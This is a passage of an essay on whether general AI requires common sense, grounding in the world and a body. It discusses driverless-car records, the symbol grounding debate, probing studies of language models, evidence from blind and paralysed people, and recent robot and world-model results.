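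A system can be right in ordinary situations and still fail in unusual ones that any adult would handle. This argument from rare cases is hard to rebut with a written test. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event on the roads, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. A driver will then meet an odd event about once every 10,000 miles, which for many is roughly once a year. Training data will contain few examples of any one kind, but a person who has never seen a sofa fall off a lorry still knows roughly what to do about it.

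Forecasters of self-driving cars underestimated this difficulty. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to the technology within about five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Google's project, now a company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in Phoenix. By September 2026 it had over 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). No company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

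Where the cars do operate, their safety record is very good. Waymo compares 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities, up to June 2026, with what human drivers would have done on similar streets:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These are the company's own figures, and the human benchmark for injuries is adjusted upward for crashes not reported to the police. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 68% reduction in crashes serious enough to report. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos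 accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car with fewer sensors, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

Crash rates are also an indirect measure of common sense. Many human crashes happen because the driver is drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A computer has none of these problems, so it could crash far less often than people do and still handle strange situations worse.

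In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of road, then drove into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because the same software could do this again on faster roads (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). In June it recalled the fleet again after its cars entered motorway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Some had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo cars also stopped in traffic during a power cut in San Francisco and failed to give way to school buses in Austin.

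The foreman who keeps people out of a wet trench would probably have stopped at the water, but many adults don't, which is why the US National Weather Service has the slogan "Turn Around Don't Drown". The construction zones are a clearer failure because there were signs to read.

### What does the driving

Waymo's success depends partly on human work as well as on its software's judgement. Before the company opens in a new city, human drivers map its streets in detail (El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026)). The map gives the car much of what a visitor would have to work out on the spot, such as where the lanes go. Waymo also decides where and when the cars may drive. Its first response to the flood was to restrict driving in bad weather and change the maps (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*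 (2026)), so people were temporarily supplying the common sense that the software lacked.

Remote staff also supply some common sense. About 70 of them are on duty at any moment for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). They advise the software but don't steer, and with more than 40 cars each, they can't be doing the ordinary driving. But Senator Markey's office (2026) describes their job as helping with difficult or confusing situations, which are the cases in dispute, so it's unclear how well the cars would cope without them.

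Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. This must come from sensors that cover all directions at once and software that has learned to predict what people will do, because a map doesn't show a child about to run into the road and an adviser would be too slow to help. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in all five cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, so what the software has learned seems to carry over from one mapped city to another.

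### Data and scale, or easy tests

One reading of this history is that common sense was a matter of data and scale. Lenat's staff typed in facts for decades with limited success, whereas language models went from near chance to near-human scores on Winograd schemas in about three years, and o1-preview's successors doubled its score on SimpleBench in about two years. Another reading is that the tests were always easier than the ability they were meant to measure. After programs passed the Winograd test, its designers said the programs still lacked common sense.

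Low scores on each new test are weak evidence for the second reading, because designers pick questions that current models get wrong. How quickly models catch up is better evidence for the first, though developers can train for a type of question once they know about it. The two readings are also compatible, since the Winograd schemas were too easy and later models know much more about everyday life than the ones that passed them.

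For common sense that people can put into words, the first reading now looks right. It is less certain when a machine has to notice on its own that something is odd and act on it. Stanford HAI reports that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars a notable exception. But those cars depend on maps, restrictions and human advisers, and they arrived years later than forecast. The delay was partly due to the stakes. A car that misjudges one odd event in a hundred may kill somebody, while an office assistant with the same failure rate could be useful straight away if someone checks its work.

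## Whether words alone can carry knowledge of the world

Language models learned most of their common sense from text, without slipping on a wet floor or watching ice melt. Some critics think this leaves their words without meaning, because a system trained only on words can relate them to one another but not to the things they stand for. This connection between symbols and things is called grounding.

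### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his question of how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, not ones "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every word you look up leads only to more characters you can't read. You could memorise the whole book without discovering which word means "horse".

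Harnad thought the problem had a solution. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, points out that he was criticising only programs made of explicit symbols and rules, and that he proposed combining them with neural networks. Not every word needs its own link to the world, because someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse". In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Harnad and his co-authors asked how few words a reader must already have linked to the world to learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions.

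Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, used a story to apply the problem to language models. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages along an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at detecting statistical patterns, but it has never seen the islands or anything on them. Once it can predict B's replies, it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk well, but then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote. Later, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help her.

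The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to convey. In symbols, it is a set of pairs $(e, i)$ of an expression and an intent, and understanding is finding $i$ when given $e$.
2. The octopus observes only the expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't contain enough information to work out the pairs.
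4. The octopus therefore cannot learn what the messages mean, however long it listens.
5. A demanding enough conversation will expose it.

Only step 5, which concerns whether a lack of grounding limits what a model can do, bears on forecasts of AGI. Steps 1 to 4 are about whether a model means what it says. A patient still gets a correct care plan even if the machine that wrote it meant nothing by it. Bender and Koller allow for such cases. They discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, they suggest, it might turn out that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

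Bender and Koller also tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots in 2026 give usable advice about bears. This isn't a fair test of step 5, since the octopus overheard two people chatting, while chatbots are trained on text that includes survival guides. But Bender and Koller held that the amount of text was irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That is true of a learner that only memorises, but the dispute is over whether a learner could do something better with text than memorise it.

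### Traces of the world in text

The main reply to step 3 is that text reflects the world people write about. People write that ropes fray, hold weight and come undone because ropes do these things. A learner that has to predict such sentences will do better by learning the pattern behind them than by memorizing each one.

You can draw an accurate map of a group of towns using only the distances between them, although the map may be rotated or mirror-reversed. The true positions of any three towns that are not in a straight line are enough to correct this. Similarly, the relations between words may carry most of the structure of what people talk about, leaving a few links to the world to fix the rest.

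There is some evidence of such structure in ordinary language. For *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026), people rated how strongly they associate words with the senses and with bodily action. The similarities between words in these ratings correlated at 0.54 with similarities calculated from how people use the words in Mandarin. So word use reflects a substantial part of the pattern in the ratings, but far from all of it.

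Researchers have also looked for maps inside models. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on about 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The training data consisted only of lists of moves, written as codes for squares, with no indication that there was a board. After training, the model proposed an illegal move about once in 10,000 attempts.

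To find out how it did this, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate program that estimates what is on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. They then altered the internal activity so that the probe would detect a different disc on some square, and the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. This shows that the model was using the information and that the probe hadn't merely found a coincidence.

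Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for real geography in Llama 2, a family of language models trained on text. They gave the models tens of thousands of place names and fitted the simplest kind of probe, which estimates a coordinate $y$ as a weighted sum of the internal activity $h$:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the same for every place. For places left out of the fitting, the largest model's estimates accounted for about 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude around the world. This is less precise than it sounds, because knowing which country a place is in is enough to do well on that measure. The probes did much worse at locating places within New York City.

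Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that such maps can be badly wrong even when a model performs well. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained impossible streets, including some that ran over the top of others. In one test, closing 1% of the streets cut the share of valid routes from almost 100% to 67%.

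The Othello and Manhattan results together are a fair answer to step 3. Sequences of symbols can teach a model about the thing that generated them, so the octopus could learn more than Bender and Koller thought it could. But as with driverless cars, the errors in what it has learned may appear only when something unusual happens.

### Thinking without senses

Some critics hold that no amount of structure would be enough, because real thought requires senses. The philosopher David Chalmers argues against them in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental images. He compares it to the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, yet knows that he exists.

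Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could do arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He argues that we can conceive of such a being without contradiction, and that we should accept what we can conceive as possible unless something specific rules it out. He considers several theories that might rule out a pure thinker, such as the theory that all concepts are made from sensory ones. In each case he finds a weaker version much more plausible, such as the theory that some concepts are made from sensory ones.

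He then works out which thoughts need senses. A pure thinker could have the concepts of number, cause, truth and itself, and could speculate that the world contains three quantities related by some law. It couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or know how to ride a bicycle. It could think about Barack Obama only as whoever fits some description, because it has no connection to him.

Language would supply some of what is missing. If the pure thinker could also receive and send text, it could learn about Obama much as people do who have only read about him. Chalmers thinks the word "Obama" would refer to the man because a chain of causes connects him to the name on the page. "Red" would still be a problem, because the talking pure thinker would be like Mary, who, in a well-known thought experiment, knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white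 room.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that a being without senses cannot think at all. Chalmers acknowledges that it doesn't show that language models think. He also argues that adding images shouldn't help a powerful model with written tasks if it already has the same information in words, and notes that the text-only and image-trained versions of GPT-4 got similar marks in standardised exams. But the condition that the model already has the same information in words is hard to meet, since much of what a nurse sees, for example, never reaches the patient's notes.

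People born blind offer the nearest human test of learning about a sense through language. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. In 2021, Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults what colour common objects are. The blind participants were less likely to answer "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They judged that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations.

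Blind people even share some associations that seem purely sensory. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life also consider red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

Surprisingly, the blind participants in Kim's experiment were weaker on simple facts than on explanations, perhaps because people rarely mention that bananas are yellow but do discuss why stop signs need to stand out. Language models have an advantage here, since they read so much that even rare remarks add up. But blind people can touch and taste a banana, so their colour words connect to many other words that are grounded in the way Harnad requires. Their success shows that someone can learn about colour without sight, but it leaves open whether a learner could do so with no senses at all.

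### What models recover of human concepts

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people more systematically. They took some 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 features, and had four models rate the same words. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text only, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. For each feature, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that it did:

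| Kind of feature | Example of a question about "flower" | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or action | How exciting is it? | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | How much do people experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | How much do people experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models therefore did best on abstract features, worse on sensory ones and worst on those to do with movement. GPT-4 accounts for all the successes in the last two rows. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on features closely linked to vision, such as how easy something is to picture, and the strength of that link explained about 70% of the variation in the advantage. For Gemini's advantage over PaLM, the figure was only 26%. Images probably helped, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, so we can't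 tell how much of the improvement came from images.

These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024, and later work suggests that a body isn't needed to close much of the gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini extra training on people's sensory and motor ratings of 2,358 words. When they tested it on other words, the correlation between the model's pattern of ratings and the human pattern had risen from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings improved its performance in English as well.

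Perhaps the model already had the relevant knowledge from text and needed to learn how to express it as a rating. Training it on the same subject in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so it may also have learned how people tend to fill in this particular questionnaire. Either way, the ratings record what people have felt and done, so the model was still learning from the experience of people with bodies.

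Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, and found that how closely the models matched people depended on the question. In one experiment, the models named four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. People often mention feelings and inner states, whereas the models mostly produced related words. The best model's mix of answers correlated with the human mix at only about 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people (individuals would agree less closely). Larger models were no better. But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked directly how much a word had to do with emotion, touch, morality and so on, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did improve.

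So the models contain a lot of information about how words relate to experience, but it doesn't affect their answers in the same way when nobody asks about it. That is a reason to doubt that their concepts are like ours. This difference would limit what they can do only in tasks that require thinking of a feeling without a prompt, as when a nurse phones a family with bad news.

### Grounding without a body

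Grounding and embodiment are easy to confuse, because in people they come together. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, separate them. By grounding they mean giving symbols consistent values that depend on something outside the symbols, and by embodiment they mean being present in physical space. They define intelligence by four properties:

- Motivation requires grounding, because symbols alone don't make one state of affairs better than another.
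- Prediction doesn't, since language models predict text very well from statistics.
- Understanding causes requires it, because an agent has to act and see what changes.
- Learning from experience requires it too, because the agent needs feedback on whether it is doing better.

They argue that none of the four needs a body, because a digital environment with consistent rules can supply the feedback. Their example is a language model that uses the internet, writes its own tools and has a human helper who follows its instructions. If asked to earn a certain amount of money, it could sell software, track which products earn the most and focus on those.

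The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of properties. Ma and Narayanan derived them from five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, Chollet's and Gottfredson's, none of which mentions physical skill. They consider the objection that a sense of how objects behave may require a body, and reply that intelligence doesn't need that sense, because it means mastery of one's own environment, which can be digital. An agent that mastered the internet would then be intelligent even if it couldn't tell that a trench was about to collapse. The reply fails if AGI is defined as covering the whole range of human cognitive tasks, because judging the trench is one of them. If we instead defined intelligence as accurate prediction, even grounding would be unnecessary. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

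Their standard for grounding is also easy to meet. People's ratings of a model's answers, which developers have used in training for years, count as grounding, and so do the results a model gets from using a tool. By that standard the leading models are already grounded to some extent, so someone could accept the whole argument and see no reason in it to expect AGI any later.

### Systems that learn from more than words

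Bender and Koller said their argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They gave the example of a model that had read all the Java programs on GitHub but had never seen any of them run. They wrote that it would be unfair to ask this model to work out what a program does. They conceded that many programs come with tests that state the right output for a given input, which would give a suitable learner partial grounding. Reinforcement learning now goes much further by rewarding a model for code that works when run, so the objection no longer applies to programming.

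The same is true of some of what cameras can record. Bender and Koller also thought it unfair to ask a model that had never seen pictures paired with text how many of the dogs in a photograph were jumping. Users now ask chatbots such questions every day. "Words alone" therefore fairly describes GPT-3.5 and much of the first stage of a newer model's training, but not the systems that forecasters are arguing about.

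Images and tools help only with what somebody has photographed or what a computer can check. An experienced nurse may notice an infected wound by its smell, and a foreman can feel through his boots that the ground has gone soft. People seldom describe these smells and sensations in detail, and photographs don't capture them.

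## Bodies and physical skill

The foreman who feels soft ground through his boots is using his body to collect information. Cases like his suggest that a general intelligence needs a body, but that could mean three different things:

- The development thesis: a mind can become generally intelligent only by learning through a body.
- The exercise thesis: even a fully developed intelligence needs a body to act on what it knows.
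- The scope thesis: physical skill is part of what "general" means, so a machine that can't lift a patient isn't AGI, however well it thinks.

Motor neurone disease left the physicist Stephen Hawking almost completely paralysed, but he kept doing physics and writing books with a computer he controlled with tiny movements of his hand and later his cheek. He needed some way to communicate, which every chatbot has. The exercise thesis is therefore false for theoretical physics, though it is true for turning a patient in bed. Even there, a machine could tell a human helper what to do, as in Ma and Narayanan's example.

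Hawking is also awkward for the scope thesis, since few people would say that his intelligence became less general as his hands stopped working. Definitions of AGI that exclude motor skill, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', fit this judgement. But the exclusion may partly reflect snobbery. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, complain that our culture has long treated penmanship as intelligence and manual dexterity as "mere" skill. They would judge a task by its complexity, whether it involves words or hands. That seems reasonable, and it would put a surgeon's handiwork on any list of impressive human abilities. A definition of AGI has to include such skill if we want to know when machines could replace every worker, but not if we are interested in mathematical research.

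The development thesis is different because no choice of definition can settle it.

### Learning through a body

In most robots of the 1980s, one part of the program built an internal description of the room, another made a plan, and a third moved the wheels. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, presented robots that had no central description. Each had several layers of control, and every layer connected the sensors directly to the motors. In one robot, the bottom layer avoided obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. His robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision.

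Brooks wanted to build up to human intelligence from such creatures. He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could sense and move well, but only a few million to get from apes to human language and expertise. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can cope with the physical world.

Brooks's robots showed that useful behaviour doesn't require an internal map, but not that reasoning would follow. The systems that now reason best started from text. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed studying complete agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper. Language models that write and test code now learn in much this way.

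The most famous evidence that learning requires movement is an experiment on kittens raised in the dark, which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported in 1963. For three hours a day, they put pairs of kittens in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other along in a carrier, so both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

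Hein and his colleagues later let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens then passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other, so the passengers' trouble was not just a general fear of moving. But other researchers found the carousel result hard to repeat. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues raced toy cars on a track to interest kittens that couldn't walk around, and these kittens did learn to see depth. Perhaps walking had helped mainly by making the kittens pay attention. Either way, a test of depth perception is weak evidence about whether a being that never moved could learn to reason.

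Some experts still support the development thesis. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. They argue that the only agents agreed to be intelligent have bodies, and that our complex behaviour is evolutionarily continuous with that of animals such as chimpanzees. They also expect an agent that explores its surroundings to discover for itself which outcomes are rewarding.

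The first argument is weak, because every agreed example of an intelligent agent is also made of living cells. Fellous and colleagues also define embodiment broadly. The system must sense its environment, act on it and keep a lasting identity, but it can be a simulation. A program controlling a simulated animal in a simulated forest would qualify. If simulated embodiment is enough, someone can accept the thesis without expecting AGI to depend on better robots.

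Pothos and Widdows take a similarly mixed position. They list embodiment as one of four elements of intelligence, along with invention, inference and self-awareness, because a body creates needs and provides facts to check ideas against. But they want a general notion of intelligence that could apply to agents without bodies.

### Is intelligence all in the brain?

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames overconfident forecasts on four fallacies:

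1. People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon.
2. They assume that whatever is easy for humans is easy for machines.
3. They describe programs with words for human abilities, such as "reading", and then take the words literally.
4. They think of intelligence as something that happens entirely in the brain and could be separated from the body.

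According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell presented the list, her fourth point is that intelligence is difficult to understand without viewing the brain as part of a body in a particular environment. She isn't claiming that the body does some of the thinking, though the point can sound that way. Her view is sensible advice for a neuroscientist, but it doesn't follow that an engineer must give an AI system a body.

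In an online forum discussion of Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, one commenter called "embodied cognition" a slippery concept. If it means that thought combines several senses, some AI systems already handle both images and text. If it means that thought is tied to perception and action, reinforcement learning agents already perceive and act. The person who started the discussion thought the paper's arguments showed at most that a mind without a body would be harder to build, not impossible.

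### People who can hardly move

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, and children with the severe forms never walk. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and teenagers with the disease and found that, on average, they did at least as well on reasoning tests as healthy children. The group included some milder cases, but the result is hard to reconcile with any theory that makes vigorous physical exploration essential to intelligence. If intelligence developed only through walking and handling things, children who could do little of either should grow up with serious difficulties in reasoning.

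Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested the idea that we understand other people's actions by mentally simulating them with our own bodies. In 2016, they reported that people born without fully developed arms could recognise and interpret hand actions as well as other people.

These cases don't show that a mind could develop without a body. People with severe motor impairments see, hear and feel, and nearly all can move their eyes or make sounds. They can therefore affect what happens around them, if only by getting a parent to fetch a toy. They also inherit a brain that evolved to control a body, and have carers who talk to them about what they are looking at. A language model has none of this. The human evidence therefore rules out a demanding version of the development thesis, but not a weaker one.

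*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Bakshi, a lawyer, argues that embodiment is one of 23 separate constraints on general intelligence, so he has no obvious motive to play down its importance. But he accepts that it "goes beyond the available evidence" to claim that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence. He defends the more moderate claim that bodily experience provides mental structures that a system cannot get from language alone.

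Part of his evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with frontal lobe damage could still reason logically but made terrible decisions. Damasio suggested that signals from the body no longer guided their choices. However, these patients still had their bodies. In 2001, Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll gave the gambling task used in this research to people whose spinal injuries cut off much of the feeling from their bodies. These people did about as well as everybody else.

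Even if the moderate claim is true, a machine might do the same work with different mental structures. The claim would help predict when AGI will arrive only if a machine failed at some important task because it lacked the human structures.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in the 1980s that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. He would probably have expected that a machine could score 150 on an IQ test and still be unable to clear a table.

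Moravec explained this by evolution. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement encode about a billion years of experience of the world, and they work so well that we don't notice them. Deliberate reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is hard for us because it is new. Something that feels effortless to us may take an enormous amount of computation.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that Moravec's paradox mostly reflects which problems researchers choose. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as telling whether a light is on, and many are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. Researchers have little reason to study the first kind and make little progress on the second. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which then look like a general pattern.

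The record since Moravec's time is also mixed. Recognising objects by sight is one of the oldest abilities he had in mind, yet computers became good at it years before they could do research mathematics. Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines, and chatbots now do it routinely. The internet contains billions of pictures and sentences from which computers can learn vision and conversation, but no comparable record of what people's muscles do. This lack of data may explain the slow progress of robots better than how long ago the skills evolved.

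Moravec's observation also doesn't support the expectation that machines will be bad at intellectual work. The commenter who found embodiment slippery pointed out that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. Another commenter replied that chess and Go are finite games, whereas mathematics is open-ended. GPT-6 Astra's results on very hard mathematics problems support the first commenter's view, at least for mathematics.

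### A child's eyes and a model's text

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and until 2025 Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text simply contains too little information to produce human-level intelligence. He compares the text used to train a language model with what a four-year-old has seen. A child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and some two million nerve fibres carry signals from the eyes to the brain. LeCun has given the sum with different figures, where a token is one of the word fragments that a language model processes:

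| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Signal per nerve fibre | 10 bytes per second | 1 byte per second |
| Child's total | about 1,150 trillion bytes | about 115 trillion bytes |
| Model's training text | 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes | 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes |
| Model's total | 20 trillion bytes | 90 trillion bytes |
| Child's total divided by model's | about 58 | about 1.3 |

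The later figure for nerve fibres is more realistic. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals in guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second, or about 10 bits (just over one byte) per second for each fibre. With this correction, and when compared with a larger model, the child no longer has a huge advantage.

Bytes are also a poor measure of what someone can learn. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what they saw a moment earlier, while a page of a textbook may summarise years of research. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a learner can discover how the world works only if the data contain regular patterns. But children born blind grow up able to reason as well as other people, so hearing and touch must be enough, even though they supply far less data than sight.

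The comparison shows that a child learns about physical objects from a kind of data that text lacks, but not that this data would be hard to supply to machines. LeCun himself notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube about every half hour.

### Models that predict video

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a program that predicts how a situation will change. If $s_t$ describes the situation now and $a_t$ is an action, the model estimates the next situation:

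$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$$

A robot can use this to plan. It tries many sequences of actions inside the model, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal, takes the first action, then looks again and repeats.

LeCun's approach turns a video into a compact summary and predicts only the summary. Predicting every pixel would be wasteful, because details such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter are unpredictable and rarely matter. Meta used this method for V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025. Engineers hid parts of clips from more than a million hours of video and trained the model to predict summaries of the missing parts. They then trained it on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including data on the arm's movements, so that it could learn what actions do.

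Meta tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, giving it pictures of the goal and of the stages on the way there. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and did the same with a box 65% of the time. The model trained on only 62 hours of robot data. It learned mostly from video and seems to have needed only a little data about movement.

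But V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has spent awake, and a four-year-old can do far more than move cups. A lack of visual data can't explain the difference.

Another world model, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore for a few minutes before it loses consistency. Developers hope to train robots in such scenes, which would be cheap and safe if the simulated physics were accurate. Saman Motamed and colleagues tested several video generators in early 2025 and found that they modeled physics poorly, and that their accuracy was unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

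### What robots can do

Many general-purpose robots now run on vision-language-action models. Developers take a model already trained on text and images from the web, then train it on recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control, so that it learns to produce movements instead of words. Bakshi objects that this reverses the order in which children learn. The robot gets its concepts of "cup" and "gently" mostly from other people's words and pictures, and learns to move afterwards. He doesn't show that the order affects performance, though, and the robots' results show more directly what they lack.

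Physical Intelligence, an American company, reported in April 2025 that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never entered. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots from around 100 homes. The robots did better in new homes as the company added more homes to the training data, and with about 100 they did nearly as well as robots trained in the test homes.

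Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got less encouraging results with the company's earlier model, π0. In more than 300 trials in their own laboratory, it succeeded at simple tasks between 20% and 50% of the time. In late 2025, a team led by Stanford researchers ran a contest called BEHAVIOR, in which programs controlled a simulated robot through 50 household chores. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, totalling about 1,200 hours. The winning program earned 26% of the available marks, including marks for partly completed chores.

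Robots do much better when the task hardly varies. Figure, another American company, said in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory, with a target of placing over 99% correctly on each shift. The company reported these numbers itself, and they cover one job in one place, so they don't show how well the robots would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

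All these results are from 2025, and the best robots of late 2026 are probably better. But Stanford HAI's 2026 report still found that robots struggled in unstructured environments, and none of the results comes close to the reliability a hospital would want from a machine lifting patients. Long chores are also harder, because a robot with an 80% success rate per step will complete ten steps without a mistake only about one time in nine.

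More data may help. Generalist AI, a robotics start-up, said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of recordings of real objects being manipulated, about 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The company found that its models improved predictably as the data increased, much as language models had.

### The missing sense of touch

Brooks, who once argued that intelligence should start with robots, is now one of the best-known sceptics about humanoid robots. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that they will not learn dexterity from videos of people working, because the videos leave out what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He cites an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person took a few seconds to pick up and light a match, but about four times as long with numb fingertips, even though they could still see.

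Brooks adds that engineers had spent decades learning to record sound and pictures before neural networks learned from the recordings. Engineers have no comparable experience of recording touch, and there is no equivalent of the internet to collect touch data from. Laboratories make touch-sensitive robot fingers, but these have produced very little data compared with the supply of video.

His argument is convincing for jobs like fastening a button or finding a vein, where the fingers block the view, but weaker for jobs where sight can replace touch. For many years, surgeons operated with remote-controlled instruments that gave them almost no sense of touch, and they learned to judge how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. Ian Waterman, who lost all sense of touch and body position below the neck at 19, taught himself to walk and dress again by watching his limbs. But the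 surgeons and Waterman already knew what pulling and gripping felt like, and Waterman had to concentrate all the time. A robot that learns from video alone starts without that knowledge, though gloves with touch sensors could record some of it while people work.

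## Learning from experience on the job

Some work needs no physical skill, yet people still get much better at it over months of practice. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks language models lack this kind of improvement. A system could meet his objection through continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after its release, without having a body or understanding words as people do.

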